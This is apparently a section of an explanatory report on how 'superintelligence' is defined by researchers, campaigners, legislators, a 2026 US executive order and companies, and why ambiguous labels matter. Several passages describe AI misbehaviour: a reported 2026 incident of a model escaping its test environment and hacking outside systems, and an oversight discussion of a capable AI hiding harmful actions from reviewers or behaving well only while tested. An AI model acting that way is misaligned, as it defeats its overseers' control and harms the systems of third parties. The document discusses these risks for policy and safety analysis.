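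The critic claims that a mind has only eight basic ways to deal with problems such as missing information or limited resources, and that better equipment cannot add a ninth. The critic would not call a machine's output intelligent if the machine could not explain it to people even with unlimited time. On this view, the main danger is that machines will make familiar kinds of mistakes at enormous speed and scale.

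The argument applies well to the 300,000 copies, whose advantage comes entirely from numbers. It also fits the six advantages of digital intelligence that Genewein and colleagues list, such as faster processing, larger working memory and perfect copying. However, most definitions of superintelligence concern what a system can do, whatever the reason. Bostrom's speed and collective superintelligence already cover systems whose lead comes from equipment, and the source of that lead makes no difference to a company that loses to such a system.

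The claim that better equipment cannot produce better thinking is less convincing. Einstein presumably used the same basic mental operations as other physicists, yet he found a theory that thousands of them together might have missed. Students can now learn that theory because understanding a theory is much easier than discovering it. Similarly, people could understand an AI's ideas even if no human group would have found them in time. The critic also concedes that the list of eight might be wrong.

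The source of an AI's advantage matters to anyone trying to limit the AI. Taking away nine-tenths of its computers would greatly weaken an AI that relied on running 300,000 copies of itself, but would do less to one whose individual copies had better ideas than any person.

### Aguirre's levels

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, puts superintelligence above collective human expertise. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should prevent the development of both AGI and superintelligence and encourage AI tools that people can control. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the same essay, sets out these levels of general-purpose AI:

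| Aguirre's level | What the AI can do | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive | Performs tasks at the average human level, sometimes better | Median person |
| Expert-competitive | Performs most tasks at expert level, with limited autonomy | Individual experts |
| Full AGI | Performs roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, without help | Best individual in each field |
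| Superintelligence | Far surpasses humans in all domains and outperforms collective human expertise | A large organisation or humanity |

Aguirre's full AGI is much more capable than DeepMind's AGI, which belongs in the first row. If full AGI were better than every human at most tasks, *Levels of AGI* would already class it as ASI. So two people might agree about what a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI or superintelligence.

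Aguirre compares full AGI, the lower of his top two levels, to the combined intelligence of a large collection of top experts, and says superintelligence has to outperform such a group. To illustrate full AGI, he asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know merged into one. He seems to mean that a full AGI would have all ten people's knowledge and skills, though one copy working at human speed would not necessarily get through ten people's work.

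The phrase "collective human expertise" does not specify how large the group is. Aguirre writes that superintelligent systems could supplant "companies, nations, or our civilization as a whole", which covers both the organisation standard and the humanity standard. At minimum, he pictures superintelligence as a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, coordinating extremely well and running at 100 times human speed. At that speed, 3,000 of them would supply DeepMind's 300,000 person-years in a year, without counting their greater ability. Whether they could outmatch humanity as a whole would depend on how many there were and how much of humanity's effort people could coordinate.

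## How do governments and companies use the word?

Aguirre wants governments to prevent superintelligence, which would require a definition that officials and courts could apply. Campaigners and US senators have each written one. In September 2026 the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, and some companies now use the word for products they already sell.

### Definitions in proposed restrictions

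The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

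This sets a high standard for breadth. An AI far ahead of everyone at programming, biology and persuasion would not qualify if it were behind people in a fifth of other tasks, no matter how dangerous it was. "Significantly" requires a margin without giving its size. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everybody working together.

A moderately superhuman AI would probably fall outside the prohibition, because its lead over the best person at any given task would be small. The Statement's wording compares performance on tasks, so this reading is more natural than one that compares the AI with each person across all tasks at once, where no human would come close. If "all humans" means everybody together, only a vastly superhuman AI would be prohibited. These differences would matter in a law, but they matter little in a short public appeal, whose signatories only have to agree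 on a general aim.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set a lower threshold in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before releasing them. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

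- It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The second condition requires AI only to match humans. "Most" could mean just over half of all domains, and the bill does not specify which humans the AI must match. By itself, this condition would cover AI that DeepMind's researchers would call AGI, and perhaps some that they would not.

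The other two conditions narrow the definition. A moderately superhuman AI that could run a long project by itself and rewrite its own code would count. One that only answered questions might not, unless its developer could easily turn it into an agent. So the bill's definition, like "takeover-capable AI", depends partly on what an AI could do to escape control, while the Statement's depends only on how well the AI performs.

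The same moderately superhuman system could be a superintelligence under the bill but not under the Statement. The definitions differ because the bill is about testing and the Statement is about a ban, and a government might reasonably want to test systems well before they reach the level at which it would ban them. But a ban that used the bill's definition could prohibit AI no more capable than an ordinary professional.

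### Executive Order 14434

President Donald Trump gave the word a much wider meaning in Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September 2026. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. They do not have to alter old regulations, contracts or grants. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text of the order.

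Section 3 defines "Super Intelligence" the way federal law already defines "artificial intelligence". CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system takes in information about its surroundings, turns that information into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options.

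An ordinary spam filter appears to fit the statute's definition of "Super Intelligence". Its makers give it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox. It takes in messages, compares them with a statistical model built from earlier ones, and decides which to block. A filter that made more mistakes than a person would still fit, because the statute sets no required range of abilities, margin of superiority or comparison group.

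Section 1 of the order claims that frontier systems, the most advanced models, do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that they increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". It therefore presents super intelligence as something beyond AI, while section 3 equates the two. The order deals with this inconsistency by treating the existing definition as provisional and asking for a new one.

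The White House justified the change in its order by saying that the old name no longer captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Trump told reporters that artificial intelligence was like fake news and described super intelligence as "far bigger than the internet" (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*). He seems to have taken "artificial" to mean "not genuine", but it can also mean "made by people", which is presumably what John McCarthy and three colleagues meant when they used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 research proposal.

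Hindustan Times also gives a political reason for the new name, describing it as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter controls on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. On 19 September, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*, Trump asked his social media followers to choose between "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". Three days later he announced a fourth option at the United Nations.

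Critics replied that the term already had a meaning. Croxton (2026) called it "an existing term of art" in *'Super Intelligence'*, a piece for the defence news site Defense One. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* reports that David Krueger, a professor who founded the campaign group Evitable, takes the word to mean AI that is vastly superhuman and therefore very difficult, if not impossible, to control.

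Krueger's definition is one of several in use, and unlike most others, it includes a prediction about control. Business Today defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every domain, by any margin. The critics' objection does not depend on their agreeing on a single meaning, because all the established definitions place superintelligence above the human level in some respect, and the order's definition does not.

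A better argument for the order is that language changes, and "artificial intelligence" was never precise either. Some current models can do things that nobody could have expected of a computer in 1955, but this is a reason to give those models their own name. Putting them under the same name as spam filters hides the difference that section 1 describes.

### A ban on superintelligence, read in two ways

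Suppose a rule said only, "No company may develop superintelligence." The table shows which systems the rule would prohibit under the order's meaning and under the Statement's. The last column shows which systems the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would class as superintelligence, although the bill would have such systems tested, not banned.

| System | Order's meaning | Statement's meaning | Superintelligence under the bill? |
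|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's fraud detector | Banned | Allowed | No |
| A chess program such as Stockfish | Banned | Allowed | No |
| A general AI, superhuman at programming and mathematics but below expert level in most fields | Banned | Allowed | Possibly, depending on which humans it must match |
| Moderately superhuman AI | Banned | Probably allowed | Yes, if it is autonomous and may be able to evade control by changing itself |
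| Vastly superhuman AI | Banned | Banned | Yes, under the same conditions |

Under the order's meaning, the rule would stop a bank from training its next fraud detector and an email provider from improving its spam filter, but under the Statement's it would probably not affect any existing product. The two meanings give the same result only in the last row. An AI with goals of its own would still be "Super Intelligence" under the order if it could also work towards objectives that people gave it.

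The Statement's reading is closer to what supporters of a ban want, but it would be harder to enforce. A fraud detector is easy to recognise before anyone builds it, but a developer may not know whether a new general model will significantly outperform all humans until after training and testing it, and by then the developer has already done what the rule forbids. A company that thought its next model had a one in ten chance of qualifying could not tell from the rule whether it was allowed to start training. A workable law would probably need a second threshold that officials could check in advance, such as the amount of computing power used.

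The order does not make the first reading legally correct. Section 3 defines the term only "for purposes of this order", so it would not affect a statute with its own definition. If Congress passed the rule above without defining the word, a court would probably look at the word's ordinary meaning and at what the legislators were trying to prevent. A judge would have good reason to reject a reading that bans spam filters, because such a ban would make little sense. But the longer federal agencies use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, the easier it becomes to argue that this is an ordinary meaning.

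A federal official who wants to warn about AI that could outmatch humanity can no longer rely on the word "superintelligence", because "Super Intelligence" covers a fraud detector in the official's other documents. The official would have to describe the AI or choose another term.

### What followed the order

The order quickly changed names but did not change the law. On the day Trump signed it, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as voluntary commitments on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Despite its title, the accord applies to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", so it covers models that already exist.

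On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, said it was updating its communications. The Food and Drug Administration adopted the new terms on 16 November and said that companies submitting information to it had no new obligations.

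Arnold & Porter stress that the order imposes no duties on private companies and contains no penalties. Trump went further in a post on 8 October, saying that the White House considers anyone "THE ENEMY" who uses "Artificial Intelligence" instead of the new term, but he did not mention any punishment.

On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's state agencies to continue using "Artificial Intelligence", whatever the federal government called it, unless the law required otherwise. In the order's text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, he accuses the federal government, without naming it, of a "craven failure" to address the technology's risks. The state and federal governments may now use different terms, AI and SI, for the same company's program.

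For now, this is mostly a nuisance. The law firm Wiley notes in an analysis published on Mondaq that many federal contracts and grant programmes use the existing statutory definition of AI, or one derived from it. It recommends that contractors who see the new term ask whether the requirements have changed. Arnold & Porter suggests that companies may want to keep the old term when citing existing laws and contracts.

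More importantly, the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation defining "Super Intelligence". The proposal had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of "artificial intelligence", and include any necessary changes to other laws. The order does not require the White House to publish the proposal, and no draft appears to have been made public by the end of November.

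The definition must reflect the capabilities described in section 1 of the order. These include amplifying human ingenuity, which a spreadsheet arguably does, and unlocking new forms of creativity. Neither involves a comparison with people, so a definition could follow the instruction without requiring an AI to outperform anyone.

If Congress limited "Super Intelligence" to the most advanced models and substituted it for "artificial intelligence" throughout federal law, a statute that now covers a bank's fraud detector might stop covering it. A broader definition could bring in software that those laws currently leave out. Only Congress can make either change. Wiley also thinks the proposed legislation could include a clause overriding state AI laws, though the order does not mention one.

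### The Securities and Exchange Commission

On the day of the deadline, Trump posted that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. He did not say for whom. He was annoyed with the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for repeatedly calling the technology "artificial", and she kept using "AI" on air the next day.

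The SEC regulates financial markets, and its powers do not extend to the words journalists use, as IBTimes UK's *Fox News Host Shannon Bream Defies Trump on Air* points out. It does oversee what listed companies tell their investors. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes several ways it could act:

- It could use its power to define terms, and tell companies that a similar term might mislead investors.
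- Its staff could issue guidance, check filings for the preferred words, and ask companies that do not use them to explain why.
- It could make a binding rule, which would probably require a formal process and an analysis of the costs to companies.

Companies might challenge a rule under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. The argument that "AI" misleads investors also seems weak, since investors have seen the term in company reports for years. An investor who knows the established meaning of "superintelligence" is more likely to be misled by the replacement.

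The SEC had not announced any formal change by 29 November, according to a Washington Post report cited by IBTimes UK. The agency had already used the new term at a public discussion on 9 November, where Atkins gave the closing remarks.

### Aims and products at Meta and Microsoft

Meta was using the word more than a year before the order, and renamed its AI team Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* reports that Meta's 2026 annual report defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence. The definition does not specify how far the AI must surpass human intelligence, in which domains, or which humans it is compared with. A moderately superhuman AI would qualify, and perhaps also one that surpassed only the average person.

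Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, uses the phrase "personal superintelligence", which he first described as an aim and now speaks of in the present tense. In July 2025 he was "excited to build" it for everyone in the world. *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It* (South, 2026) quotes his later forecast to investors that Meta was "on track to deliver" it to billions of people. In late October 2026 he said, "Muse is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*.

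Zuckerberg's sentence could mean that Muse, Meta's existing AI assistant, already is a superintelligence, or that Meta will use Muse to distribute one when it exists. To support the first reading, Meta would have to show that Muse surpasses human intelligence, which is the standard in its own annual report.

"Personal" describes who gets the AI, not how capable it is. *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published an essay in August 2026 arguing that Meta should share superintelligence "with as many people and businesses as possible". If "superintelligence" meant vastly superhuman AI, this would give billions of people control over systems that all of humanity could not match. He presumably means something much weaker, such as an assistant that is better than its owner at most things.

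Microsoft's term "humanist superintelligence" limits what the AI is for. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, introduced it in November 2025 to describe very advanced AI that always serves people, works within set limits, and tends to concentrate on particular problems. He contrasted this with an unbounded, highly autonomous system. He was stating an aim, not describing a finished product. Microsoft's "medical superintelligence" fits his description. But Bostrom's definition and the Statement's both require breadth, so Microsoft could achieve its aim with an AI that was superhuman in only a few domains and wouldn't count as a superintelligence under either definition.

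### Chief executives after the order

Technology companies differ on whether to call AI "superintelligence". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* summarises a CNBC report on earnings calls for the third quarter of 2026. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", while the chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept "AI".

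A Yahoo Finance post, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI" in the same earnings week* (2026), claims that all three companies switched to "SI" in their written earnings releases. The post is weak evidence because it does not quote the releases. It does not necessarily contradict CNBC, because Microsoft could have used one term in writing while its chief executive used the other on the call.

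Musk has gone furthest, saying he would rename SpaceXAI, his AI business, SpaceXSI and correcting himself at a White House event after saying "AI". SpaceX now reports results for a "Super Intelligence" segment, which had $7.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips* explains that the segment operates the chatbot Grok and rents out computing capacity. Renting out computers does not require any particular level of intelligence, so investors cannot treat the segment's revenue as income from superhuman AI.

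Musk's new usage also conflicts with his own forecasts. In January he distinguished AI smarter than any human from AI smarter than all of humanity, and expected the second around 2030. If "super intelligence" just means AI, SpaceX already earns billions from it, and the term no longer helps anyone tell whether AI has reached either level.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. By the end of the month he was also using "superintelligence" and describing its benefits for discovery, productivity and health. He was more likely following the government's new vocabulary than claiming, as the two statements literally imply, that AI had gone from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than four weeks.

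Tom's Guide warns that when a chatbot is called a superintelligence, people who believe it may check the chatbot's answers less carefully or let it do more on their behalf. This is plausible, though the article offers no evidence that it has happened. The article recommends asking what a company measured, who evaluated the system, and whether the results hold outside the conditions the company chose.

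The new usage would also make company filings harder to interpret. The Motley Fool searched filings from January 2023 to mid-October 2026 for terms such as "AGI" and "superintelligence", and found 29 companies that had used them about their own business. Fourteen described the technology as an opportunity and six as a risk. Of 515 large American companies, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta used any of the stronger terms. If the SEC required the term "super intelligence" and a repeat search included the two-word spelling, the total could rise from one company to 437 even if their software's abilities had not changed.

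## Do separate labels help?

When a word has two meanings in common use, a bad argument can look like a good one. For example:

1. Superintelligence would defeat humanity if the two came into conflict.
2. A company will soon build superintelligence.
3. Therefore, a company will soon build something that would defeat humanity in a conflict.

The conclusion follows only if "superintelligence" means the same thing in both premises. But people may accept the first premise because they picture vastly superhuman AI, and the second because they have read forecasts about moderately superhuman AI. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. The table shows what happens to each premise if the meaning stays fixed.

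| Meaning throughout | Would it defeat humanity? | Will a company build it soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately superhuman AI | Uncertain, because a large and well-prepared group of people might match it | Some forecasters think so |
| Vastly superhuman AI | Very probably, unless it had few resources | Forecasts about the lower level do not show this |

The conclusion would follow if moderately superhuman AI quickly led to vastly superhuman AI, because the first company to build the weaker kind would soon have the stronger kind too. But this premise is one of the most disputed claims in the subject. Chalmers thought it might fail because each improvement could be smaller than the last.

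Leaving the premise out can greatly inflate someone's confidence. Suppose a person is 80 per cent sure that moderately superhuman AI will arrive by 2030, gives it an even chance of quickly leading to vastly superhuman AI, and is 90 per cent sure that such an AI would win a conflict. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 36 per cent. If the person uses one word for both levels and forgets the middle step, the result is 72 per cent.

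Another way to repair the argument is to claim that moderately superhuman AI could defeat humanity without getting any smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this is possible, so using the two terms interchangeably does little harm to their case. It is a bigger problem for someone who thinks good defences could hold off the weaker AI, because it hides where that person disagrees with them.

### The reassuring version

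The same mistake can make people too relaxed:

1. The superintelligence that already exists is harmless.
2. Therefore, superintelligence is harmless.

If "superintelligence" includes chess programs, the premise is reasonable, but the conclusion covers only systems like them. If it means vastly superhuman AI, the premise is about something that doesn't exist. To extend the conclusion from chess programs to vastly superhuman AI, someone would have to show that what makes the weaker system safe also applies to the stronger one. Stockfish is safe largely because it can only choose chess moves, a limitation that a general AI would not have.

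The argument fails for a different reason under the US government's new usage, in which "Super Intelligence" means all AI, because some existing AI is clearly not harmless. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and hacked other organisations' systems, as described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

A third argument is that superintelligence is decades away, so rules for it can wait. This might be true of vastly superhuman AI, but moderately superhuman AI could arrive much sooner and need its own rules.

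Separate labels make it harder to switch meanings without noticing, so the missing premise is easier to see and dispute, but they do not settle any of these arguments. The same ambiguity affects official documents. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* gives the example of a hypothetical government report on the risks of "super intelligence", which could be about today's chatbots, more autonomous agents, or a future system smarter than any human.

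### Different levels may need different safety plans

Oversight means people, or AI systems they trust, check what an AI is doing and stop it if necessary. This could work on moderately superhuman AI. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as when a mathematician follows a proof she could not have discovered. A team of experts can also spend a month checking what the AI did in a day.

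With vastly superhuman AI, the experts might not recognise a harmful action even after studying it. If the AI designed a machine that nobody understood, they might have to build it to find out what it did. Testing the AI beforehand would not help much if it could tell when it was being tested and behaved well until the test was over.

The difference can be large even if the reviewers work just as hard. Suppose they catch 90 per cent of harmful actions and shut the system down when they catch one. An AI that tried to cause harm would probably fail at its first attempt. If a far more capable AI could hide its actions so well that reviewers caught only 1 per cent of them, it could make 68 attempts and still have a better than even chance of not being caught.

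Hendrycks and colleagues make a related distinction between "tame" problems, which have clear boundaries and criteria for success, and "wicked" problems, which do not. They class finding ways to make current AIs follow instructions as tame, and steering a population of rapidly evolving AIs as wicked. They expect that safeguards for such a population will have to evolve along with it, so a method that makes current AIs follow instructions might be little use for steering it.

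Separate labels can discourage a developer from treating success with moderately superhuman AI as proof that the same plan will work later. But they don't specify exactly when to change plans, and how hard an AI is to control depends on more than its level. A moderately superhuman AI with access to all of a company's computers might be harder to control than a more capable one that could only answer questions.

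### Keep the word, describe the system or name the milestone

Some people object to weakening the established meaning of "superintelligence". One participant in the debate over "overwhelming superintelligence" asked why people were giving up on the unmodified word so quickly, since hardly anyone used to call Deep Blue or a calculator a superintelligence. Another pointed out that Superman is much stronger than the strongest human. Keeping the old meaning would also make decades of earlier work easier to read.

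The older definitions disagree, so people would first have to choose which meaning to defend. They would also have to contend with companies that benefit from the weaker meaning. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist quoted in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, says that AI developers have "every interest in calling it super, hyper, superior and whatnot intelligence". Journalists also use the word loosely. The technology writer M. G. Siegler quotes a *Wall Street Journal* sentence in which "AI superintelligence" and "AGI" mean the same thing.

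The US government has added to the confusion. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes a press briefing on 13 November, when all US flights were grounded. A reporter asked whether the problem could be related to AI. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, replied that "we call it 'SI' around here" and that nobody could rule anything out yet. He meant ordinary AI, but a listener who knew only the older meaning of "superintelligence" might have thought he was refusing to rule out an attack by one.

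The government's usage may not last. Simon Coghlan, a lecturer in digital ethics, doubts that it will catch on with the public, according to The Week.

Raemon's alternative is to use a more specific phrase for anything that needs a fixed meaning, which avoids repeated corrections. If most safety researchers study systems only a little beyond humans and call them weak superintelligences, anyone who insists that "superintelligence" means something overwhelming will have to keep correcting them.

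A specific phrase works best if it means what it sounds like. One participant in the same debate cited "meta-honesty" as an example, which Yudkowsky defined as being at least as honest as a highly honest person and always being honest about when one would lie. Most people who heard the word would guess only the second part. "AI that all of humanity could not match" does not have this problem, but it is long, and anyone who uses it repeatedly will want to shorten it, most obviously to "superintelligence".

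Helen Toner prefers to avoid broad labels where possible and name the milestone that matters. She compares "AGI" to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but not from inside. When all AI was narrow, the term was useful even though people defined it differently. Today's best systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so the term now misleads. One person might use it for OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third for AI that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness.

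According to Toner, people often use "AGI" to predict that the world will change once AI reaches a certain point. She would rather they named the point and explained why it matters. She suggests four options:

| Milestone | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| AI research and development is fully automated | An intelligence explosion |
| AI is as adaptable as humans | Massive job losses that cannot be reversed |
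| AI is self-sufficient | It no longer needs humans for energy, chips or anything else, and could dispense with them |
| AI is conscious or otherwise has moral status | Humans should treat it very differently |

Naming a milestone makes equivocation harder. Someone who says "a company will soon automate AI research, and this will cause an intelligence explosion" has stated the premise that the argument about superintelligence left out, so a critic can accept the first half of the claim and reject the second.

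The milestones are not perfectly clear either. People could disagree about whether AI research is "fully" automated if humans still choose its goals, or about which humans an AI has to match in adaptability. The milestones also don't form a scale. An AI could become self-sufficient without being conscious, and neither milestone indicates whether the AI is moderately or vastly superhuman.

People also use "AGI" to say that AI still has a long way to go. Toner suggests saying "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or "superintelligence" instead. She considers "superintelligence" vague but far enough from current AI to be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues also use "superintelligence", and their abstract does not mention AGI.

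This may be only a temporary solution. One of Toner's readers replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing. By Toner's own reasoning, the word stops being useful once existing systems meet some people's definitions of it, and all existing systems meet the US government's definition.

A vague threshold could be particularly dangerous in the strategy Hendrycks and colleagues propose, in which countries deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. They list defining the thresholds for escalation as a wicked problem. If one government thought the threat applied to moderately superhuman AI and its rival thought it applied only to vastly superhuman AI, the rival could trigger an attack without knowing it had crossed the first government's threshold.

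For people who expect AI to transform the world completely, Toner recommends describing vivid events instead of levels of ability. She quotes Ajeya Cotra's complaint that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over. One alternative is "civilization's energy output is 10x-ing every year". Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, so four years of such growth would take it past the total power of the sunlight reaching Earth, a change no one would confuse with the effects of a better chatbot. But such events are more useful for explaining a prediction than for deciding when to act, because it might be too late by the time they happened.

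### Definitions for building, studying and regulating AI

No single definition is likely to suit everyone. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It distinguishes three purposes a definition can serve and does not single out one definition as correct.

Researchers who want to build advanced AI need to agree on their field's scope and goal. They tend to define AI by its form, such as whether it is general or human-like, or by the method that might produce it. "Superintelligence" and "AGI" are definitions by form.

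The second purpose is sociotechnical research, which studies AI together with the people and organisations around it. Definitions based on AI's effects or its dangerous abilities are usually more useful for this research. An economist studying unemployment, for example, might care more about a cheap narrow system that replaces a million workers than about a moderately superhuman AI that most companies can't afford.

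Regulators need a definition to determine who has to obey a rule. The review lists criteria from Jonas Schuett, who has written on legal definitions of AI. He says a definition should be neither too broad nor too narrow, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others add that developers should be able to tell in advance whether a model will qualify. "Vastly superhuman AI" is fairly easy to understand but hard to measure. Like the definition in the Statement on Superintelligence, it is also hard to apply before training.

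A badly chosen term can defeat the purpose of a law. In the 1960s, the Outer Space Treaty was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space by banning countries from placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. A ban on AI that outperforms humans at "essentially all" tasks might have a similar loophole, since a developer could deliberately leave a dangerous system bad at enough harmless tasks to escape the ban.

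More precise terms can fail too. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by how many operations it could theoretically perform per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. A law that identified superintelligence by computing power could become outdated in the same way.

Definitions also affect how people see AI. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* cites research in which the definition of "AI research" determined which measures analysts used to compare countries, and so which country seemed to be ahead. Other research found that policymakers favour definitions based on human-like performance, while AI researchers favour ones based on technical function. The researchers suggested that policymakers' preference might make them focus more on future threats.

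For many policy purposes, the review favors "general-purpose AI system" and "foundation model", since some of these systems already exist and neither term sets an upper limit on ability. Without a limit, however, neither term separates moderately from vastly superhuman AI. The review also gives a good reason to keep more futuristic terms in public debate. Some companies say they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence, and the public can reasonably discuss whether they should, even if the companies turn out to be wrong about what they can achieve.

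### What new names cannot do

A new name can become vague just as the old one did. "AGI" was a new term in the early 2000s, when people used it to contrast general systems with narrow ones. When it became too vague, others began using "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which Toner implies means the same thing. A clumsy name such as "overwhelming superintelligence" might keep its meaning longer because companies would not want it in their advertisements. But journalists and politicians might avoid it too, and anyone could shorten it to "superintelligence".

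Two names can also make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. One AI governance researcher prefers "risks from increasingly advanced AI systems" to "risks from AGI" because "AGI" suggests an identifiable point at which the risks become catastrophic. In Chalmers's series, each generation improves on the last by only 10 per cent, so any line between "moderately" and "vastly" superhuman would separate two very similar systems. Drawing a line might still be worthwhile, just as the law has to set an age of adulthood even though people do not suddenly mature on their eighteenth birthday.

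Names for the far end of the scale have a different problem: they can sound like fantasy. "Godlike AI" is the most obvious example, but many people find even "superintelligence" too much like science fiction. The Institute for Law & AI's review warns that governments may be slow to act on a technology that people see as speculative, even if it is close. Separate labels could make this worse, because an official might prepare for moderately superhuman AI but dismiss vastly superhuman AI as fiction, even though it could follow within a year.

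But if people talk about a future system as the next level on a scale, they may assume that somebody is bound to build it, and discuss how to cope with it without asking whether anyone should build it.

### Do labels change people's judgements?

No published experiment appears to have compared people's reactions to "superintelligence", "AGI" and the newer names. Researchers could test this directly by giving randomly chosen groups the same description of a system under different names, then asking how capable or dangerous it seemed. Researchers have tested other words for AI, with mixed results.

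*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on systems that make decisions or help people make them. The first had 397 participants and used ten terms, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program" and "robot". Each participant saw only one term, so each term had about 40 participants if the groups were equal. They rated properties such as how complex and controllable the system seemed, and whether it or a person would be better at various tasks.

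The second experiment gave 622 participants descriptions of systems that hired, evaluated or organised workers. The researchers took the descriptions from an earlier study and changed the word for the system. Across the two experiments, the choice of term affected how people perceived the systems, including how complex the systems seemed, and how people evaluated them, including how much they trusted them.

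*Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* reports that the terms used for AI affected people's anxiety about it. The researchers collected AI-related words from 705 participants, then tested them in an experiment with 552.

On the other hand, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that a different kind of wording had little effect. They had 815 people read passages about AI, some with language that attributes human characteristics to AI and some without it. The wording made no substantial difference to the readers' views. A separate text about the dangers of AI did change people's views, so the participants could be influenced. The researchers note that repeated exposure over a longer period might still have an effect.

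These results are compatible. Langer and colleagues point out that people rely more on a label when they have little other information. Participants in their first experiment had only the term, while Hou's read whole passages. Changing "moderately superhuman AI" to "superintelligence" might therefore matter more in a headline or a poll question than in a long article that explains what the system can do.

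A familiar label can also mean different things to different people. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the survey firm Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20 per cent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Among those who considered only effects on individuals, 62 per cent agreed and 10 per cent disagreed. Among those who also considered effects on society, 31 per cent agreed and 39 per cent disagreed.

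The survey shows that a single percentage for "AI" can combine answers to quite different questions, and a poll about "superintelligence" would probably have the same problem. Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers, which the survey cannot show because the firm did not assign people to think about individuals or society. Those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to think about its effects on society.

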